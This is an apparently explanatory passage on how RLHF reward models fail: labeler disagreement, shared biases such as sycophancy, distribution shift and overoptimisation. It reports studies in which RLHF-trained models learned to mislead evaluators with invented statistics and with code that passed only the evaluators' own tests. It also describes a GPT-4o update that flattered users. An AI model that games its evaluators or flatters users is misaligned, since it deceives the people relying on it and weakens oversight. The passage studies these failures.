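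The fitted ranking matches only 67% of the votes, but a system that followed it would give users an average value of 0.94. A ranking that puts the terse instructions first would match 73% of the votes but lower that average to 0.60, so in this case the reward model that predicts votes less accurately serves users better.

That good result depends on the plumber advice being in the data. If developers compare only the other two answers, the terse instructions win by 60% to 40% and get the higher score. The retained value falls to 64%, even though nobody has changed their values or made a mistake. So when people's values differ, the specification error depends partly on which answers developers choose to compare.

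Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how bad such losses can become. They use a measure from voting theory called distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. A method with a distortion of 5 may deliver as little as a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

A simple case with two answers, A and B, shows where the loss comes from. Each person gives each answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by 10. Suppose 90% of people value A at 0.023 and B at 0, while the other 10% value B at 1 and A at 0. The larger group barely cares, so its members choose A only about 56% of the time. The smaller group almost always chooses B. A still gets 50.2% of the votes, and a reward model that fits the votes perfectly will score A higher. But A's average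 value is only 0.021, compared with 0.1 for B, so the retained value is about 21%.

With two answers, the ratio in this kind of example can approach about half the multiplier, which is 5 here. The ratio has no limit if people choose without randomness, because a person who barely prefers A then votes for it as reliably as someone who needs it. Some of the inconsistency in people's choices is therefore useful because it shows how little they care. Reducing each pair to a majority label discards this information.

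One remedy is to estimate the spread of opinion about each answer as well as the average. In the version that Fang and colleagues study, each answer has a mean score r and a standard deviation s, and the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 1 between the means, with both standard deviations at 1, gives a probability of 76%. So does a gap of 10 with both standard deviations at 10. Fang and colleagues prove that this always happens. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone can't fix the scale of either.

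Their solution is to ask two further questions about single answers, such as whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. These two thresholds are set at 0 and 1. If 84% of judgments put an answer above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the higher one, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 60% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 4. The second answer is far more divisive, but its average score wouldn't show this.

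Fang and colleagues report better results than standard reward models on four datasets with diverging preferences, but they took the extra judgments from other reward models and AI judges because existing datasets rarely include them. The estimated spread may therefore partly reflect how those models rate responses. Even with human judgments, a large standard deviation could come from careless annotators as easily as from people who want different things. Separating the two would require repeated judgments from the same people, or at least a record of who gave each one.

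## How far labelers' choices are from expert and considered judgement

Labelers can agree with each other, repeat the same choices a month later, and still prefer the worse answer. Whether a choice is a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it. Suppose a user asks about chest pain, and a labeler prefers a reassuring answer to one that advises going to hospital. Most other labelers might agree with her, but a cardiologist might not. She might also change her mind after learning what the symptoms can mean.

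The example contains four standards: one labeler's choice, the majority's choice, an expert's verdict, and what the labeler would endorse on reflection. Researchers routinely compare labelers with each other and with experts, and sometimes compare a majority with an expert. To estimate what a labeler would endorse on reflection, they mostly use substitutes, such as the verdicts people reach with unlimited time or after discussion.

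The right standard for judging labelers' choices depends on the purpose of the labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes labelers who extend the developers' own judgment, labelers who provide evidence about some other matter, and labelers who have the authority to decide it. Disagreement with a developer's settled view is an error if labelers only stand in for the developers, but not in itself an error if they have authority, because their decision then overrides the developer's view.

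### Labelers and researchers from 2019 to 2022

In an early project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an author and a labeler picked the same answer 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts (±5 points for both). They chose among several answers, so these figures aren't comparable with agreement on pairs. The disagreement was also systematic, because labelers liked summaries that copied from the text. The trained system wrote summaries that labelers rated highly but researchers considered fairly poor.

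Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) described this problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and tried to fix it. They wanted summaries that were good by their own judgment, and they hired labelers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. They gave new labelers practice comparisons with feedback, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. Labelers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons (standard error 2 points), while researchers agreed with each other on 73% (standard error 4 points).

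If everyone slips independently, the agreement formula turns these rates into estimates of reliability, the share of pairs on which a person picks the better summary. For a researcher with reliability q, q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73, so q ≈ 0.84. The labelers' reliability p then follows from their 77% agreement with researchers:

p = (0.77 − 0.16) / 0.68 ≈ 0.90

| | Agreement used | Estimated reliability | Range of one standard error |
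|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 73% ± 4 with each other | 84% | 81% to 87% |
| Labelers | 77% ± 2 with researchers | 90% | 85% to 94% |

By these estimates, a labeler who was always right would agree with a researcher only 84% of the time, so the researchers were not an error-free standard. The estimates don't establish that the labelers were better than the researchers, because the four-point difference between the agreement rates is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 points.

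The training also makes it doubtful that labelers and researchers make mistakes independently. Labelers who received feedback from several researchers could have learned the researchers' average taste, and would then agree with each researcher more often than the researchers agree with each other. They would also have learned any flaw in that taste, so the 77% would include agreement on shared mistakes.

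Stiennon and colleagues also found that, on training comparisons that enough labelers had judged, one labeler agreed with researchers 72% of the time and a majority of three agreed with them 77% of the time. Independent mistakes would produce almost exactly this gain. Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons, so if their mistakes were independent, each was right on about 83% of pairs and a majority of three would be right on about 92%. That majority would agree with a researcher as reliable as a single labeler 78% of the time. If labelers had disagreed because they chose at random when the options were close, the majority's choices on those pairs would also have been random, and agreement would have stayed at 72%. However, a majority that outvotes a minority with different values would produce the same gain as independent mistakes, so the result doesn't show that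 the outvoted labelers were careless.

The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, 80% on the easiest, and 95% on comparisons they had discussed. The 95% figure probably comes closest to considered judgment, but it measures agreement within a small group of colleagues, and people outside the group might have settled on different answers.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports a much lower figure. Researchers at Anthropic agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of some 320 comparisons, with a standard error of nearly three points. Bai and colleagues had chosen the workers for the quality of their writing and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* treats the project as an example of labels as evidence. Agreement of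 63% would be poor if the workers were supposed to imitate the researchers, but it is harder to interpret if they were supposed to contribute their own views.

Even if the crowdworkers' and researchers' slips were independent, their 63% agreement is consistent with a wide range of crowdworker accuracy. The crowdworkers were right on 63% of pairs if the researchers never slipped, on 69% if the researchers were as reliable as those of Stiennon and colleagues, and on about 75% if both groups were equally reliable. Some of the crowdworkers' errors must have been random, because the largest reward model trained on their labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often than they did. A model fitted to many people's choices averages out some of their individual slips.

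### When experts disagree with experts

Experts can disagree even when they spend a long time on each judgement. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI collected work tasks from 44 occupations and asked professionals in each occupation to compare finished work without knowing who or what had produced it. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two professionals agreed 70.8% of the time, and a professional agreed with an automated grader built on GPT-5 65.7% of the time.

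The agreement formula doesn't apply directly to these figures, because professionals could declare a tie, and a tie against a clear verdict counts as half an agreement. A grader who always declared a tie would score at least 50%. Many professionals also considered style, format and appearance, so they could disagree about more than whether the work was correct. They agreed most about the weaker AI systems, whose work was easier to tell apart from a person's.

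The automated grader was only five points behind the professionals on average, but it agreed with them less on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own responses. A five-point difference would be fairly harmless if it came from scattered mistakes, but more serious if the grader favours one family of systems.

In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, physicians judge whether an answer meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, most of which had two graders. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians giving verdicts independently at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement,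 is therefore a little under 0.4. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite HealthBench's own evaluation, in which agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between a physician and a model.

Differences between individual physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case and on chance. Missing information was one cause of disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a request lacked context or was ambiguously worded as when it had no uncertainty, while real medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. This suggests that better-informed physicians would agree more often, and that an expert's verdict on an incomplete case is not fully considered either, although missing information explained only about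 3% of the variation in disagreement.

*Whose Gold?*, by the independent researcher Jha (2026), is the most direct recent comparison of crowdworkers with experts. It uses MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs. To avoid having to resolve disagreements within a group, the main analysis kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, and their verdicts differed on 23.6% when pairs that only one group called a tie are included.

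Jha calls the 9.2% a floor, because pairs on which people agree tend to be easier. But it is a floor on disagreement between the groups, not on the effect of expertise, because slips also cause disagreement. If four equally reliable judges can't declare ties and each slip on 16.4% of pairs, the rate estimated for InstructGPT's labelers, they will disagree even without a difference in expertise. Split into two groups of two, they will choose opposite winners on about 7% of the pairs on which each group is unanimous. Jha also compared two groups with expertise, the researchers behind the MT-Bench benchmark and the experts they recruited. They reversed each other's verdicts on 8.5% of 246 comparable cases, nearly the same rate as crowdworkers and experts.

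AI judges provide better evidence of a systematic difference. All three language models Jha tested agreed more with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. The models' judgments may reflect preferences similar to the crowdworkers', perhaps because developers trained them on labels from similar workers, or the crowdworkers' verdicts may have been less noisy. Jha considers the cause unknown. In either case, a developer who checks an AI judge against crowdworkers will get a higher agreement rate than one who checks it against experts.

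In both MultiPref and MT-Bench, the ranking of six chatbots was the same whichever group's verdicts Jha used, because most reversals cancelled out in the averages. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so it may be more sensitive to the choice of annotators. Jha expects this but didn't test it.

### Approval that moves away from the truth

Several results show labelers erring in the same direction. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model was wrong with high confidence on three examples, each time scoring a polished, misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance. Researchers had written the worst of these examples by hand, so it probably differed from anything in the training data.

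The clearest experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The paper trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. To count as correct, an answer had to match the one settled on by a group of three to five readers with no time limit, and a program had to pass an average of 34 tests.

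For the questions, Wen and colleagues ran the training twice, once with a reward model based on careful human ratings of similar arguments and once with one based on ordinary votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own. A new group of people, who earned more for correct verdicts, then judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question, and ten students had ten minutes per program.

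| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct after training, but evaluators approved of them more often. Each question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The evaluators tried at least as hard after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

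The trained models had become better at appearing correct. On the questions, they invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of. In one example, the program written after training passed all the evaluator's own tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% of the full set for the program written before training.

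Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the training run, so adding evaluators of the same kind wouldn't have removed the error. A model trained on actual correctness was correct more often and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment also compares hurried judgements with considered ones. Even before RLHF, evaluators given three minutes disagreed with readers who had no time limit on more than 40% of the questions. Much of this is due to the task, since the passages were about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and the evaluators also had to judge a persuasive argument. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the skill of the evaluators, so their results don't show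 how quickly the error would shrink with more time.

### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Users also rate answers higher when the answers agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one with hypothetical conversations and one with live ones. In both, participants compared a sycophantic AI model, which validated whatever the user thought, with one that didn't. They rated the sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. These ratings don't show what participants would have thought after learning that the model validated everyone.

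OpenAI encountered the same preference on a much larger scale. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a follow-up post quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers told OpenAI before the release that the model seemed slightly "off", but ordinary users liked it in trials that compared it with the earlier version, and OpenAI released it.

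In this case, applying the different standards led to different conclusions, and the majority's choice was misleading. A larger trial would only have measured users' approval more precisely. Many users objected after seeing how the model behaved in general, which is some evidence that they didn't endorse what their ratings had rewarded. But the users who objected weren't necessarily the ones who had given the high ratings, and OpenAI's account includes no error rate to compare with the experimental figures.

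Another way to approach endorsed preferences is to ask people directly what they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares people's stated priorities with their evaluations of chatbot answers in PRISM, a public dataset that contains both. The stated priorities matched the qualities people perceived in the answers they favoured. On average, however, they hardly matched the measurable text features the researchers had designed to represent those qualities. Requests about length were an exception, perhaps because anyone can see how long an answer is. The mismatch may arise because people who value accuracy reward answers that seem accurate to them, whether or not they are, or because the features represented the qualities badly.

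Experts may also disagree about such cases. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 answers to people who wanted emotional support. They agreed well on how far an answer soothed the person (kappa 0.80) and fairly well on how far it reframed the problem (0.69), but much less on how far it endorsed the person's position (0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64). Comfort is sometimes what a person wants on reflection, so a reward model should encourage it without encouraging flattery, but even experts find that distinction hard to draw consistently.

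### Why a consistent bias is worse than random error

Suppose labelers choose the worse answer on 20% of pairs. In one case, each labeler slips at random. In the other, every labeler falls for flattery, and the flattering answer is the worse one on a fifth of the pairs. A single labeler has the same error rate in both cases, but the majority's error rate is very different:

| Labelers per pair | Majority wrong, random slips | Majority wrong, shared bias |
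|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 20% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 20% |

Even a moderate bias shared by labelers can make a majority vote less reliable than one person's choice. If each labeler has a 60% chance of preferring the flattering answer when it is worse, the majority of 25 independent labelers will prefer it about 85% of the time. A reward model trained on many single labels has the same problem, because it learns what people choose on average.

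Training a system on the reward model then strengthens the bias. Suppose people would, on reflection, score a plain answer 0.5 above a flattering one, but flattery adds 1 to the latter's score when they choose quickly. Labelers then choose the flattering answer 62% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it 0.5 higher. Under the RLHF objective with τ = 0.1, if the two answers start out equally likely, training makes the flattering one about 148 times as likely as the plain one, so of the two, the system produces the flattering one more than 99% of the time.

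Labelers' random mistakes share no feature that a system could learn to produce. But a system can flatter people in almost any conversation, so learning this one habit can raise its score on thousands of different prompts. Bai and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may exploit any such failure of a reward model, raising the system's score without producing behavior that people consider better.

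The biased reward model would also have higher held-out accuracy. On such pairs, a model that always ranks the flattering answer higher would match 62% of the labels, while one that always favors the answer people would endorse on reflection would match 38%.

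## How much accuracy falls on unfamiliar inputs

A reward model learns its labelers' choices, including their biases, from one set of prompts and answers, but it then has to score different ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls one form of this problem the "reward-model generalization gap". It is the difference between the model's accuracy in predicting preferences on its training distribution and its accuracy on answers from the system that developers optimise against it.

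The mildest shift only changes how common familiar inputs are. Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly on general questions but 40% on legal ones, and legal questions make up 5% of the test set. Its held-out accuracy is 87.5%. If a law firm adopts the system and half the questions become legal, accuracy falls to 65%, even though the model saw both kinds of question in training. Most published tests use larger shifts, where the prompts or answers look unlike those in the training data.

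### New prompts, languages and subjects

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a small reward model trained on the English summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, and used software to translate the prompts (source texts), the answers (summaries) or both into French, Spanish and German.

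| Source text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing, while translating the source text removed only 9%. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. The model may be scoring summaries mostly by their own qualities, such as fluency, rather than by how well they match the source text. If so, it would fail to penalize a fluent summary of the wrong text.

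Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, also found that new prompts alone can leave accuracy unchanged. They trained reward models to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. On new statements with the same eight answers, accuracy stayed at 100%. But the task was very easy, since the models only had to recognise agreement.

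When the subject changes, both the prompts and the answers become unfamiliar. In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues trained reward models from six open language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on comparisons between answers to general requests. Average accuracy was 75.2% on held-out pairs of answers to general requests and 62.1% on pairs about mathematics and code. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole 13-point difference, because the mathematics and code pairs came from other benchmarks and could be harder.

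The same experiment included implicit reward models, which are language models fitted directly to the comparisons. Their score for an answer depends on how much training has raised the probability of producing it. They were more accurate on mathematics and code (72.0%) than on the held-out general pairs (64.6%). Unfamiliar subjects presumably don't make a reward model more accurate, so differences between test sets can hide a fall in accuracy as well as exaggerate one.

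When Razin and colleagues trained ordinary reward models only on mathematics, the models were 97.1% accurate on new mathematics pairs but only 50.5% accurate on general requests and code, which is no better than guessing.

### Answers from a different or stronger model

According to a survey by Liu and colleagues, Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured reasoning steps, while Qwen models write longer responses. The survey cites a study in which the accuracy of implicit reward models fell by up to 7% when a different model wrote the answers. Implicit reward models also generalised worse than ordinary ones.

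A stronger writer may also produce two nearly correct answers, which are hard to judge between even when the style is familiar. The professionals in GDPval, for example, agreed with each other most about the work of weaker AI systems. To isolate the effect of unfamiliar answers, researchers would need to compare pairs of equal difficulty, such as pairs on which experts agree equally often. Otherwise, a fall in accuracy could come from close calls, where errors do little harm, or from misjudging unfamiliar answers, which could do much more harm.

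### The same meaning in different words

Rewording a pair largely avoids this problem, because the better answer should still be better by about the same amount. Razin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the answers in their general test set or translate them into French or Spanish. The average accuracy of ordinary reward models fell from 75.2% to 66.5%.

Implicit reward models can fail almost completely when answers are reworded. In the experiment with agreeing and disagreeing answers, they ranked all the original pairs correctly but only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs, while ordinary reward models ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly. An implicit reward model's score depends on the probability of the exact words, so training that favours one phrasing of agreement can lower the score of another. An ordinary reward model calculates its score from an internal representation of the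 whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench pairs. Some were natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others were deliberate distractions, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of a correct program. These are the results for a reward model that they trained in the standard way:

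| Type of pair | Original accuracy | Accuracy after changes | Fall from paraphrase | Fall from other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points | 15.9 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points | 17.1 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points | 9.1 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points | 21.9 points |

Few users wrap their text in ten quotation marks or add misleading comments to code, so the average falls don't estimate how much accuracy would fall in normal use. Natural changes aren't perfectly controlled, since a paraphrase can accidentally introduce or remove a mistake.

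Another change revealed a flaw in the original benchmark. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the right answer always put its result in a box and the wrong answer always put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped these formats, accuracy could drop from over 95% to 73%. Part of the original score therefore came from recognising the box, and the lower figure is probably closer to how well the model judges mathematics.

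Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On ordinary chat, the average fall in accuracy shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points. But 3.1 points of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, and only 4.3 from higher accuracy on the changed ones, so a smaller fall is not always a better result. The new reward model still seems more useful, since systems that relied on it won up to 59% of comparisons against those that used the standard one.

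### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

A reward model's confidence in a verdict is the Bradley–Terry probability it gives to the answer it scores higher. The model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 80%. LeVine and colleagues sorted verdicts into ten bands by confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. The calibration error in their table is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band.

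Translating the summaries made calibration worse, but translating only the source texts improved it. If the model was overconfident in every confidence band, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus the calibration error. On that assumption, translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points but confidence by only about 1 point. Translating the source texts lowered accuracy by 2 points and confidence by nearly 6, which brought confidence closer to accuracy.

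LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with increasing probability. With moderate changes to the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence. As the text became nonsense, the drop in confidence caught up with the drop in accuracy, and calibration became better than on ordinary text. But a model that is 50% confident and right half the time is well calibrated without being useful for choosing between two answers. It is also unclear whether the original labels still apply to such garbled text.

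The dangerous inputs are therefore those close to the training data, where the reward model makes more mistakes but remains confident. Since training responds to the size of score gaps, confident mistakes push a system harder towards worse answers. LeVine and colleagues tried automatically flagging pairs whose answers both received low scores, but this gives only a weak warning. Given one pair with translated summaries and one without, the check would identify the translated pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All these results concern one reward model from 2023, so newer ones may be better or worse calibrated.

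### Reward Auditor and the limits of accuracy

Accuracy changes only when the reward model changes which answer it scores higher. If it scores the better answer 3 points higher before a change and 0.2 points higher afterwards, it ranks the pair correctly both times, but its confidence falls from 95% to 55%. Training on the smaller gap would favour the better answer much less strongly.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, measure these changes directly. For each test pair, they subtract the reward model's confidence in the preferred answer after a change from its confidence before the change. The effect size is the average of these differences divided by their standard deviation. To test whether a fall could be due to chance, they randomly flip the signs of the differences many times and count how often this produces an equally strong result. They also correct for testing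 ten kinds of change at once, since one of ten tests may easily look significant by chance.

Five of the changes affect prompts, such as typing errors and irrelevant web links, and five affect answers, such as synonyms, Markdown formatting and translation. Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench. On its chat questions, translating the answers significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, while putting quotation marks around the prompt did so for only two. The changes had much less effect on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

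The effect size doesn't measure how serious a drop is. If confidence drops by 0.01 on average and the drops have a standard deviation of 0.01, the effect size is 1. If it drops by 0.1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.4, the effect size is 0.25, although the average drop is ten times as large.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether their measure predicts the quality of trained systems. They chose five reward models with low risk by their measure and five with high risk. They used each model to train two systems, one on clean prompts and answers and the other on prompts and answers altered in the ways they had studied. GPT-5 then compared the two systems' answers, and the share of comparisons won by the system trained on altered data showed how well training had withstood the changes.

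The rank correlation between the measured risk and this win rate was −0.881, so riskier reward models tended to produce systems with lower win rates. The correlation between the change in accuracy and the win rate was only −0.261 (p = 0.47). It also had the wrong sign. Zang and colleagues counted an improvement in accuracy as positive, so greater improvement was weakly associated with a lower win rate.

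This is evidence against using the fall in accuracy as a substitute for the loss in the trained system, but it doesn't show that accuracy is uninformative. With ten reward models, a rough 95% interval for the weaker correlation runs from −0.77 to 0.44, which includes a moderately useful relationship. The choice of models also favoured the new measure, because they were picked for extreme values on it, which tends to strengthen its correlation with anything related to it. The win rate compares two systems trained with the same reward model, so a poor reward model could score well if both systems were equally bad.

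### Carrying an average error to a new distribution

Without a test on the new inputs, mathematics can still limit the error if the new distribution isn't too different from the old one. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove such a bound. Let e be the reward model's score for an answer minus the answer's true value, and let w be the answer's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. The average error on the new distribution is the same as the average of w × e on the training distribution. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives

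|average of e on new inputs| ≤ √C × √(average of e² on training inputs), where C = average of w² on training inputs

The second square root is the root-mean-square error, an average that gives large errors extra weight. C is called the coverage coefficient here, although Tang and colleagues use that name for its square root. C is 1 if the two distributions are identical and grows as the new distribution concentrates on inputs that were rare in training. For the law firm, legal questions become ten times as common and the others about half as common, so C is 0.05 × 10² + 0.95 × 0.53², or about 5.3. The average error can therefore be up to √5.3, or about 2.3, times the original root-mean-square error.

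C is infinite and the bound is useless if the new distribution includes anything that had zero probability in training. For example, the bound gives no guarantee on French inputs for a reward model trained only on English. C can also be infinite when every possible answer had some chance of appearing in training. Suppose answer k has probability 3/4^k in training and 1/2^k afterwards, for k = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Each of the infinitely many answers then adds 1/3 to C.

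Best-of-n selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of n answers from a language model, gives an exact value. Assume the training answers came from the same language model and no two scores are equal. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the share of answers that score lower than a given one. The given answer wins only if the other n − 1 answers all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n answers could be the winner, so w = n·u^(n−1). Averaging w² over all values of u from 0 to 1 gives

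C = n² / (2n − 1)

With a root-mean-square error of 0.5 in training, the bound grows as follows:

| Answers to choose from | C | √C | Largest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 32.3 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,024 | 512.3 | 22.6 | 11.3 |

At n = 64, the scores of the selected answers could therefore exceed their true values by 2.8 on average, but only if scores have no fixed range. Tang and colleagues assume that scores and true values both lie between 0 and 1, so no error can exceed 1 and a bound of 2.8 adds no information.

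Tang and colleagues show that when both the prompts and the answers shift, √C is at most the product of a factor for each. If the law firm also picks the best of 64 answers, √C is at most 2.3 × 5.7, or about 13, and the largest possible average error rises from 2.8 to 6.5.

The bound describes the worst case, not the likely one. For best-of-64 selection, the error reaches 2.8 only if it grows in exact proportion to w. The reward model would then be almost perfect on the lower-scoring half of answers and overrate the very highest-scoring ones by about 5.6. If errors instead averaged zero at every score, the average error after selection would also be zero. Measurements of overoptimisation can show which pattern is closer to reality.

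When large errors are rare, the simpler bound from quantilizers can be tighter. If the reward model overrates one answer in 10,000 by 1 and is otherwise correct, its root-mean-square error is 0.01, so the coverage bound at n = 64 is 0.057. Selection can make that answer at most 64 times as likely, so the quantilizer bound on the average error is 0.0064.

Both calculations need an input that held-out accuracy doesn't provide. Tang and colleagues note that preference labels on pairs typically don't reveal the root-mean-square error, because the true value of each answer is unknown.

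### Why one measured fall doesn't limit another

A test on translated answers measures accuracy only on translated answers. A reward model could rank them all correctly and still prefer every answer containing a fake quotation, if no fake quotation appeared in the test.

Real reward models show similar differences. Razin and colleagues' mathematics models scored 98.8% on another mathematics benchmark, above their original 97.1%, but did no better than guessing on general requests and code. In Zang and colleagues' audit, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's confidence in the preferred chat answers rose when both answers gained Markdown formatting (effect size −0.49) but fell when both were translated (0.55).

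Models that are sensitive to one kind of change are sometimes sensitive to another. Across the 26 models, the correlation between sensitivity to prompt changes and sensitivity to answer changes was 0.90 on requests that a system should refuse, but 0.47 on chat and 0.38 on mathematics, where it wasn't statistically significant. A drop in accuracy under one kind of change can therefore be a useful warning about another, but stable accuracy under one is weak evidence that accuracy will be stable under another.

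A measured error rate limits the error rate in use if the test included each kind of input often enough. If a reward model ranks 4% of test pairs wrongly, and no kind of pair becomes more than five times as common in use, its error rate in use can be at most 20%. But if legal questions made up 1% of the test and later make up half of all questions, they become 50 times as common. The model could have got every legal question wrong and still had an overall error rate of 4% on the test, so developers would need to test legal questions separately.

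## What happens to the error when a system is trained against the reward model

Training and best-of-n selection both favour answers that the reward model scores highly. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so overrated answers are more common among the top scores than in general, even if the reward model overrates and underrates answers equally often. Optimisation therefore comes close to selecting answers because the reward model scores them wrongly. A law firm that adopts an AI system also changes what the reward model has to score, but it doesn't choose its questions for that reason.

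### Selecting for mistakes

Suppose an answer's score U is its true value V plus an error X. Both vary normally around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is unrelated to the true value. Such a reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. The average true value of answers with score U is

U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = U / 2

The highest-scoring of 64 answers has an average score of about 3.3, and half of that is error. The reward model therefore overrates the selected answer by about 1.7 on average, although its average error over all 64 answers is zero.

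*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this case regressional Goodhart. The score overestimates the true value, but a higher score still means a higher true value on average, so stronger selection does not lower the average true value. If true value starts to fall as the score rises, the errors must follow some other pattern.

### How true value rises and then falls

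Gao and colleagues looked for such a fall at OpenAI. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored their answers.

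They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of 5.9 and a d of 2.4. They set the starting model's gold score to 0 and fitted two curves to the score R:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

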